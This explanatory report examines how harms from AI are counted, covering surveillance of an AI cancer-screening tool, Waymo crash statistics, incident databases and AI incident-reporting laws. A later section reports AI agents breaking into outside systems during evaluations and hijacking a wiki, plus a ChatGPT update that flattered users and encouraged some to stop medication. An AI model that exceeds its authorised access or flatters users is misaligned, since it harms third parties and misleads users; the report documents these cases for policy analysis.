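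The clinics are unlikely to notice the change either. If 50 of them share the screening equally, the average number of missed cancers per clinic rises from 1.2 to 1.8. If doctors report 5% of missed cancers, the FDA will receive four or five reports instead of three. The harm from rofecoxib was hard to detect for the same reason, because the drug added cases of an illness that was already common.

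It is also unclear what to count as harm from the device. Suppose radiologists working without the tool would find 80% of the cancers and miss 120. With the tool, 30 more patients now miss an early diagnosis than when it was used with the old scanners, but 30 fewer than if radiologists worked without it. A regulator would want to know about the decline because someone may be able to fix it, but withdrawing the tool would lead to more missed cancers.

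False positives also go unreported. If the tool flags more healthy people, some will have unnecessary biopsies, and most of them will be relieved by the result and won't complain. Lin and colleagues doubt that MAUDE captures diagnostic errors that are discovered only later. They suggest defining standard adverse events for AI devices, such as missed diagnoses and unnecessary biopsies. This would make reports easier to compare, but someone would still have to notice each error to report it.

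### Checking the device's answers against later diagnoses

The alternative is active surveillance, in which a hospital or manufacturer checks the tool's answers for every patient, whether or not anyone suspects a mistake. The system stores each answer with the software version, the scanner and the date. Analysts link these records to biopsy results and cancer registries. They might count a cancer as missed if a doctor diagnoses it within a year of a negative scan. They then calculate the share of cancers the tool detected, and investigate if it drops below a preset limit.

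This requires a lot of patients, because only those with cancer provide information about missed cancers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from a known rate of 90% to 85%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, analysts need about

(1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15))² ÷ (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 315 cancers

At 6 cancers per 1,000 people, this means screening about 53,000 people. A clinic that screens 10,000 people a year would need more than five years. Ten such clinics pooling their data would need about six months, plus the year of follow-up. If the tool fails only in a group that makes up a tenth of the patients, the clinics would need to screen about ten times as many people to detect the same drop within that group.

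Follow-up also misses some cancers. Some patients move away, and their later diagnoses never enter the records. Doctors also look harder for cancer in people whom the tool has flagged, so cancers in the others may remain undiagnosed for longer than a year. Both problems make the tool look more accurate than it is. Radiologists can reduce the second problem by rereading a random sample of negative scans, but they would need to read many scans to find a few cancers. If the tool reports 95,000 scans as negative and 90 of those patients have cancer, radiologists would have to read about 1,000 scans for each missed cancer in the sample, and they would overlook some of those cancers themselves.

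An easier check, which requires no diagnoses, is to track how often the tool flags a scan. If it normally flags 5% and the figure falls to 3% after a change of scanners, 10,000 scans will produce about 300 flags instead of 500. The clinics could see this within weeks. But the check can give a false alarm if a change in the patients alters the share of flagged scans, and it can miss a loss of accuracy if the tool still flags 5% of scans but chooses the wrong ones.

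Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA a report every three months if they have substantially updated the training data or the conditions of use have changed. They acknowledge that the patient population can change without the manufacturer's knowledge. Hospitals have patients' later diagnoses, but a single hospital rarely has enough of them. Lin and colleagues therefore suggest automated monitoring, possibly through links to electronic health records. That would come closest to the existing systems for vaccines, but it would require hospitals to record which tool and version produced each result.

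The FDA has taken only preliminary steps in this direction. In January 2025 it released draft guidance for AI-enabled devices, which includes the data and documentation it expects from manufacturers. That September it asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use, but it proposed no new requirements. The FDA may also lack the staff to do much more. Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency was struggling to keep up with the number of AI devices after losing key employees. A health department spokesperson said the agency was trying to expand its capacity.

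Reports should appear in real time once MAUDE's data are in AEMS, the FDA's combined database, according to UA.News' *55% of US summary medical device reports filed late*. Faster publication would help analysts spot a cluster of visible malfunctions sooner, but they still wouldn't know how many scans a tool has read or how many cancers it has missed.

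## What do crash reports show about automated vehicles?

Automated vehicles are the kind of AI for which researchers can best calculate a rate of harm. A driverless taxi company knows how far its cars have driven and usually learns of every collision from their sensors, and US regulators require it to report those collisions. But companies don't have to report their mileage to the federal government, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US car insurers.

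### Which crashes companies have to report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required crash reports since 2021. Its current rules, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025, and apply to named manufacturers and operators. They cover automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which can steer and brake but requires a human driver to pay attention the whole time. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, whether or not the system was at fault.

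| System | Crashes to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days after the company learns of it |
| Automated driving only | A vehicle is towed away | 5 days |
| Automated driving only | Other crashes with damage probably above $1,000, or with less damage if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the following month |

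NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold the software version, the written description of the crash, and whether the car was in conditions it was designed for. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day. Reports can still be incomplete. In 2024 Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, reached a settlement with NHTSA because it had not fully reported a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

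Before June 2025, companies had to report almost any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot, so a drop in reports after that date would not show that the vehicles had become safer.

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars there to report every collision that causes an injury or any damage. They must report each collision within ten days and their miles driven every year, according to Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. Researchers can therefore calculate the number of collisions per mile.

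Data on Level 2 systems often lack a complete count of crashes and comparable mileage. The cars belong to private owners, so the manufacturer may never hear about a crash unless the car transmits data or somebody complains. As with medical devices, a manufacturer with more reports doesn't necessarily have the more dangerous product.

### How well press reports track the crashes

Most AI systems have no comparable reporting rules, so people who study their harms often rely on the press. To test how many incidents the press covers, Abraham and colleagues compared California automated-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from news stories, with the collisions that companies had to report to the state. The database recorded 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports a month.

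The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. The press count therefore accounts for only about 1.5% (0.123 squared) of the month-to-month variation in collisions. News stories often appear late, but shifting the press count by up to six months raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

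The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases of risk, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". They did this once with the press incidents and once with the mandatory reports. The two versions agreed in 15.3% of 85 months, or 13 months. Given how often each phase appeared in each version, chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7%, or about 8 months. Cohen's kappa expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

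(0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

Some of this disagreement was unavoidable. The press reported no incidents in 46 of the months, and the researchers assigned those months to a phase that never occurred in the version based on mandatory reports. The two versions could therefore have agreed in at most 39 months, or 46%. The database also included a few incidents outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision. The dates given in the paper, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74 months, not 85. Even so, a correlation this weak suggests that the number of news stories is a poor guide to the number of crashes.

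Abraham and colleagues also divided the press incidents by the miles driven in California from December 2020 to November 2024. The number of incidents stayed flat while mileage grew, so the rate appeared to fall. They take this as a sign that the incidents are explained by increased driving rather than increased danger. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the rate had no real trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. The result also covers only crashes that reached the press, which may not follow the same trend as crashes in general.

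### Waymo's crash rate and the human one

Waymo staff wrote the latest peer-reviewed comparison, which covers 56.7 million driverless miles (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*). It found 79% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

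IIHS researchers have since checked the claim with their own method. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal, used the federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and police data from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers started with 1,692 records of crashes involving any company's automated vehicles. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped those that happened off public roads, those in which a human was driving and those that weren't really crashes, which left 736.

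Waymo's cars drove about 50 million of these miles without a human driver, compared with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same areas. Both figures exclude freeways. These are the main results for crashes serious enough that somebody would probably have told the police:

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
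| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another vehicle hit it from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

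Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower than the human rate, and chance can't explain a difference that large. The rates in some individual rows are much less certain. For example, the three crashes with cyclists are compatible with a rate anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high.

Waymo publishes newer figures on its Safety Impact web page, covering 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than expected at the human rate, 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The additional miles also make the figure for cyclists clearer. Waymo counts 9 crashes that injured a cyclist, compared with 65 expected.

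### Crashes that human drivers never report

Comparing Waymo's crash reports directly with police records of human drivers' crashes would make the robotaxis look worse than they are. Waymo has to report a dented bumper to NHTSA, but many human drivers would exchange phone numbers and never call the police. An estimate that both IIHS and Waymo cite suggests that police never learn of about 32% of US injury crashes.

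Waymo adjusts for injury crashes missing from police records by raising the human crash rate. If the records contain only 68% of injury crashes, the full number is 1.47 times the recorded number. The correction has a modest effect on the result. Waymo's percentages imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected at the corrected human rate, a reduction of 82%. Without the correction, the expected number would be 1,024 × 0.68, or about 696, and the reduction would be 74%. Waymo didn't correct the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

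The correction has a much larger effect on minor crashes. Waymo's page gives the unreported share of property damage crashes as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. Correcting for the first figure multiplies the police count by 2.5, and correcting for the second multiplies it by 3.3. Waymo acknowledges that the share may vary from city to city, so a national average may not fit the places where it operates.

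Teoh and colleagues instead reduced the number of automated-vehicle crashes. They read the description of each one and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the rest. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of the 736 crashes. The following table shows how much the comparison depends on these judgements. The first and last rows are calculated from the counts in the paper:

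| Which of Waymo's driverless crashes count | Crashes | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row isn't a fair comparison because it compares every reported crash, however minor, with crashes that reached the police. But anyone who divides the raw reports by the mileage will get that result. Waymo's true rate would equal the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly rejected about 139 of the 308 crashes they considered too minor.

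Police involvement provides a rough check. Across all companies, the reports mentioned police in 16% of the "no" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 68% of the "yes" crashes. If the same shares apply to Waymo's driverless crashes, police were involved in about 83 of them, and Waymo's rate would be 59% lower than the human rate rather than 68% lower. The count of 83 may be too high, since police may take more interest in a minor crash when one of the cars has no driver.

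### Is the comparison fair?

Even the IIHS study depends on Waymo for mileage and crash descriptions. Waymo would need to have overstated its miles more than threefold to hide a crash rate as high as the human one, which is hard to believe for a service this closely watched. Biased descriptions are a more realistic problem. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to read operators' crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but the model reached that conclusion in only 7. The descriptions may influence human readers in the same way. Jang's calculation from the contact points still supports the finding about rear-end crashes. In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated vehicles rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle rear-ended them.

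IIHS also has a connection to Waymo, since its researchers Teoh and Kidd helped write a checklist for studies of this kind with Waymo researchers. However, IIHS is funded by insurers, who would lose money by underestimating crashes.

Critics also ask whether Waymo's cars drive on easier roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. The researchers couldn't adjust for this because nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit. They also used human data for whole urban areas, although Waymo served only part of each. The San Francisco area, for example, included Oakland and other places around the bay.

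Waymo addresses this problem by giving more weight to human crashes in the parts of a city where its cars drive most. This weighting makes a large difference in San Francisco. After correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.87 (1.27 before correction). Waymo's own rate is 0.67, which is 90% below its own benchmark and 64% below the corrected IIHS figure. The periods differ somewhat, but much of the claimed advantage there seems to depend on the choice of streets. Waymo's rate is still substantially lower than either benchmark.

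The comparison provides little evidence about driving in snow, because the cities in both studies get hardly any. Neither study adjusts for time of day. Driving late at night is generally more dangerous, and 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. If that is because Waymo's cars drive more at night, adjusting for time of day would favour Waymo.

A different objection is that the average human driver is too low a standard, as the title of Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests. The average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average doesn't make a vehicle "safe". Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows what happens when they replace existing traffic, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive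 people drive.

Insurance claims allow a comparison with drivers of newer cars, who are a somewhat better comparison group than all drivers. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles, found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's vehicles than for all drivers and 90% fewer than for drivers of newer cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Newer cars have better safety equipment, but their drivers can still be drunk, so this comparison only partly answers the objection.

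Robotaxi crashes also injure fewer people partly because the cars are often empty, which has nothing to do with how well they drive. About half of Waymo's cars in the IIHS crash sample had no one inside. Jang compared crashes of similar severity and found an injury in 28% of those involving driverless vehicles and 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless vehicle had someone inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference in injury rates, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo reports about the same reduction in airbag crashes as in injury crashes.

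None of these results can be applied to other companies. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes serious enough for the IIHS count, but nobody can compare its crash rate with Waymo's without knowing its driverless mileage. Jang could include every operator only by comparing types of crash instead of rates. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless vehicles than for human drivers, but a company's vehicles could fit that pattern and still crash more often than people do.

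### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even this fleet provides little information about them. Suppose people die on US roads at a rate of 1.26 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet with no deaths has to drive

3 ÷ (1.26/100 million) ≈ 240 million miles

before the 95% upper limit on its death rate falls below the human rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, which gives a range of roughly 210 to 270 million miles.

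Waymo's 271.3 million miles now exceed that range, but the calculation only works if there have been no deaths. There were no fatal crashes in the federal data that Teoh and colleagues used, which end in 2024. Waymo's current page combines deaths with serious injuries, and its percentages imply about three such crashes in total. Up to three of them could therefore have been fatal, apart from any cases still waiting for a police report. The upper limit depends heavily on the number:

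| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper limit per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

Only a record of zero would put the limit below 1.26. But the national figure isn't a good benchmark for Waymo, because it includes freeways and rural roads. It also counts deaths per mile, whereas a company's record counts its vehicles in fatal crashes. A two-car collision that kills one person counts as one death but two vehicles in a fatal crash.

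The IIHS data are a closer match. Human drivers in the four areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, we would expect about six fatal crashes in Waymo's mileage. If Waymo had zero or one, the upper limit on its rate would be below the human rate. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to show a statistically significant difference in deaths, and it doesn't report deaths separately.

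The calculation also assumes that the risk of a fatal crash was the same for every mile, but Waymo updates its software and keeps moving into new areas. It had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so more than a third of its total comes from the first half of 2026. If an update changed the risk of a fatal crash, the miles driven before it could no longer be used to calculate the limit. At the pace of early 2026, the fleet would need about 14 months to drive another 240 million miles.

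## What do incident databases and reporting laws capture about general-purpose AI?

General-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude can do many kinds of tasks, so the harms people attribute to them range from bad medical advice to fraud. Robotaxi companies have to report crashes, but no comparable rule makes chatbot developers report every injury their products may have contributed to. Most public counts of AI incidents come from news stories instead.

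### How the databases collect incidents

The two best-known collections are the AI Incident Database, which supplied the press reports of vehicle incidents discussed above, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the monitor. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe how both work:

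| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| How cases arrive | Volunteers submit articles and editors review them | A news service supplies groups of related articles and a language model sorts them |
| What counts as an incident | An alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system | An event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of several listed harms |
| Entries in mid-2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly have become incidents |
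| Main counting problem | One entry can stand for many cases | One case can have many entries |

The OECD monitor has six times as many incidents, although the two collections probably draw on much the same news. Much of the difference probably comes from how they count. The OECD's software processes news in four-day windows, so it may treat articles that appear further apart as separate events. If a newspaper covers a death in March, a lawsuit over it in June and a settlement the following January, the monitor may list three incidents. It also picks up articles about general trends rather than particular events.

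Mengesha and colleagues searched both collections for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. Matches in the OECD monitor rose almost tenfold, from 8 for 2024 to 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and trend articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. With so few cases, chance could easily explain that increase.

Editors of the AI Incident Database combine articles about the same event, so it contains fewer duplicates, but the number of harms each entry covers varies enormously. The same search found 2 entries for 2024, each about one suicide, and 12 for 2025. A language model estimated that those 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Nearly all of these conversations came from two entries, one based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking,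 the other on a survey of harmful chatbot personas. Three other entries described safety tests rather than conversations with real users. The increase from 2024 to 2025 is sixfold if an analyst counts entries, but at least 5,000-fold if they count estimated harms.

The database also depends on a small group of volunteers. 123 named contributors sent in 84% of its 5,866 submissions, and most of them submit a case when they happen to read about it. If a few of the busiest lost interest, the count would fall even with no change in how much harm AI systems were causing.

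An event has to pass six steps to reach either collection. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and pass it to someone who will report it. Then the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its definition. Small differences at each step multiply. If, hypothetically, a dramatic event had a 90% chance of passing each step and a slow, subtle harm had a 30% chance, about 53% of the dramatic events would get an entry, but only about 1 in 1,400 of the subtle harms would.

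Both collections therefore over-represent sudden, dramatic events and events covered in English-language news. A shocking answer from a US chatbot that spreads on social media will very probably get an entry. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single applicant is likely to discover the pattern, and the bank may replace the model before anyone notices it.

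They still consider the databases a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so many cases are missing. This is fair for the number of alleged harms, but the AI Incident Database accepts allegations, so its count is a lower bound on the harm AI caused only if enough of them are true.

### More use, more attention or more harm?

As with vaccine reports, the count depends on exposure, risk and completeness, and for most AI systems nobody outside the company knows even the exposure. With invented numbers, at least four different explanations fit a doubling of the count:

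| | Uses | Harms per million uses | Share recorded | Incidents in the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 million | 10 | 2% | 20 |
| Year 2, if use doubled | 200 million | 10 | 2% | 40 |
| Year 2, if press attention doubled | 100 million | 10 | 4% | 40 |
| Year 2, if AI became more dangerous | 100 million | 20 | 2% | 40 |
| Year 2, if AI became safer but use quadrupled | 400 million | 5 | 2% | 40 |

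Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these explanations by estimating harm and exposure independently for two periods. The analyst first writes a narrow question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. The risk per use has risen if harm grows faster than exposure, and fallen if harm grows more slowly, though more people may still be getting hurt. Analysts using this method give up if the plausible range for either quantity spans more than a factor of 100.

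Researchers applied the method to chatbots and self-harm and found that harmful conversations had increased in total but made up a smaller share of conversations about self-harm. They couldn't determine the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

Comparing two periods is safer than estimating a rate when the bias stays the same, because it then cancels out. But press coverage of AI has changed a lot. A single lawsuit can make journalists look for similar cases, and the share of harms that reach a database may then rise several times over. In California, the number of press stories about automated vehicles had almost no relationship with the number of collisions that companies reported to the state. There is little reason to expect a closer relationship for chatbots, because their failures usually happen in private.

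### What companies have to report by law

Legal duties could fill some of the gaps, because a developer may know about incidents that never reach the news. These are the main laws as of December 2026:

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What qualifies | Deadline | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No duty to publish reports |
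| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | The same kinds of harm; EU reporting timelines also list serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; in practice 2 to 15 days | No duty to publish reports |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models (the most capable ones), to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Catastrophic harm; loss of control or theft of a model that causes death or injury; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
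| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Large developers of frontier models, to the state | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | 72 hours | No duty to publish individual reports |

The EU's high-risk category includes AI used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. Article 73, the reporting duty, was due to take effect on August 2, 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for most high-risk uses to December 2, 2027, and for AI safety components in regulated products to August 2, 2028. Regulators can't expect many reports under Article 73 before those dates, whether or not the reporting duty was formally postponed too.

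The reporting duty for general-purpose models is already in force, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says a first report is due within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harms. Companies must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

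The American laws cover much less. SB 53, as signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If a chatbot contributed to one user's suicide, the incident would not meet that threshold. The EU definition includes single deaths and indirect causes, so it could cover this case, but someone at the company would have to learn of the death and suspect a connection with the chatbot.

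The EU and California reporting laws are unlikely to produce a usable count of harms soon. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's two reporting duties send reports to different authorities, which don't have to combine or publish them. Outsiders have learned about individual reports from Commission spokespeople. California's summaries may eventually provide totals, but only for harms that are extremely rare by definition.

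The number of reports will also depend on how companies interpret the reporting threshold. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its AI agents took over a German website. AI agents are systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves, such as browsing websites or running programs. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the event met the legal definition of a serious incident, because nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed and there was no obvious serious harm to property. He writes for a company that sells compliance training, but his reading of the definition is plausible. OpenAI had signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

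Yet OpenAI filed no formal report about a different security incident, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be before a company must report it. The Commission's draft guidance on what counts as a serious incident doesn't settle this, because it covers high-risk systems and not general-purpose models, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. If one company can report one doubtful case and not another, differences between companies' report counts will partly reflect how cautious their lawyers are.

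Near misses are another gap. Hennis notes that the Act doesn't mention them, although companies should consider them under the Code of Practice when they identify and reassess risks. Companies may therefore have a fuller record than the regulator, and the public can't see either record.

### How long AI break-ins took to come to light

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly accessed outside systems without permission. These events give a rough measure of how long an AI incident can stay hidden.

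Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible and had done it during an internal evaluation (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to July 11–13.

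On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

The German website was DseWiki, a collaborative site for software developers. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used it as a noticeboard between May 11 and July 2, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Four outside researchers published their findings on September 4, and the Commission confirmed three days later that it had a report from OpenAI. In Australia, unauthorised access to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, took place on June 18, and the government received a report on September 10.

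| Event | Happened | Found | Disclosed | Days from start to disclosure | Who found it | Test or ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | By July 16; OpenAI traced it to its agents on July 20 | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | 5, or 10 for OpenAI's role | Hugging Face | Internal test |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | | July 30 | About 90 to 120 | | Test |
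| DseWiki | May 11–July 2 | | September 4 | 116 | Outside researchers | Unclear |
| Australian Medicare | June 18 | | September 10, to the government | 84 | | |

Three of the four delays were about three to four months. Four events are too few to establish a typical delay, and the sample leaves out incidents not yet disclosed. If an agent broke into a system in November 2026 and disclosure took 100 days, the case would become public in February 2027 at the earliest. A list compiled in December would miss it but include incidents from that autumn that were disclosed quickly, so the average delay would look too short.

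Detection seems to depend on the victim. Hugging Face noticed an attack on its systems within days. DseWiki was dormant, so probably nobody was watching it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* states that none of the monitoring in place caught the agents and that people outside OpenAI found them. Hennis cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership knew for weeks before saying anything publicly. Both could be true if the company learned of the activity late and then took weeks to disclose it. Attacks on victims with little security staff are likely to be missing from the count.

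The EU deadlines would not have prevented most of this delay, because they are counted from when a company learns that its model was involved. A company can therefore meet a five-day deadline and still report months after the event. The Commission would not say when it received the DseWiki report, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met its deadline.

It is also unclear whether the AI Act applies to systems under test. The Act exempts research and testing of models that aren't on the market, and MLex (2026) reports that lawyers and lawmakers disagree about what happens when a model escapes a test and affects real systems. The Next Web reports that OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face breach mainly on a model it had never released. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this breach was reportable but that future ones like it may not be. SB 53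 has a more basic gap because, as signed, it counts a loss of control only if someone is injured or killed, and a break-in to a computer system usually injures nobody.

None of these events can be turned into a rate. At least two happened during tests, so their rate would have to be calculated per test run rather than per customer, and companies don't normally publish the number of test runs. The number of cases also depends on the unit used to count them. The researchers attributed 14,666 edits on DseWiki to 3,103 agents, which could count as one incident, 3,103 or 14,666. A regulator would have to choose one unit before comparing one year with the next.

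### The case for adverse event reporting

Several researchers want governments to collect reports about AI much as they do for drugs and vaccines. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue that many risks of general-purpose AI depend on who uses it and how, so tests before release can't reveal them all. They propose that developers and users send structured reports to a government body, which could change the rules as evidence accumulates. A policy brief by three of these researchers, Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), adds that such a system could start small and wouldn't require a large new agency. It compares AI with social media, whose effects on mental health surprised policymakers because nobody had to monitor them.

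*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also recommends adverse event reporting. It suggests that existing regulators could often deal with the harms that reporting reveals, so a reporting system need not wait for new AI rules.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and people soon complained online that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. The company withdrew the update after about a week. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, use this case to argue for a permanent system for users to report bad experiences with a particular product. They point out that the complaints worked because the fault affected almost everyone and made for entertaining posts. A fault that affects only people who write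 in Tamil, for example, might never attract enough attention.

A reporting system tied to one product would also avoid a weakness of the press databases, which mix every kind of AI system and often describe how people used a system rather than how it failed. For example, one entry that Dai and colleagues mention is about police in New Orleans who used banned facial recognition software, and it doesn't include how often the software is wrong.

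Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked for lessons in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. In eight of them, the reporting regime includes more than an independent database. They conclude that one system can rarely serve both learning and accountability, because learning from mistakes requires that people can report them without fear of punishment, while holding companies to account requires the power to punish them. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI combine the two purposes, since companies report to the same institution that can fine them. This gives companies a reason to decide that a doubtful case falls below the reporting threshold.

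Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary schemes for different groups, such as pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. One study estimated that the regulator's systems received reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff sent 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. The 91% reporting rate is far higher than the 6% median for adverse drug reactions, but a pilot usually notices a bird strike and knows that it caused the damage, while few AI harms are so obvious.

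Ordinary users currently have few official channels for reporting harm. The EU's new complaints tool excludes complaints about the obligations of general-purpose model providers, according to Help Net Security, and complainants must give their names. Employees and contractors of AI companies can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool. Their reports could reveal incidents that a company has hidden, but they will not produce a steady count of harm to users.

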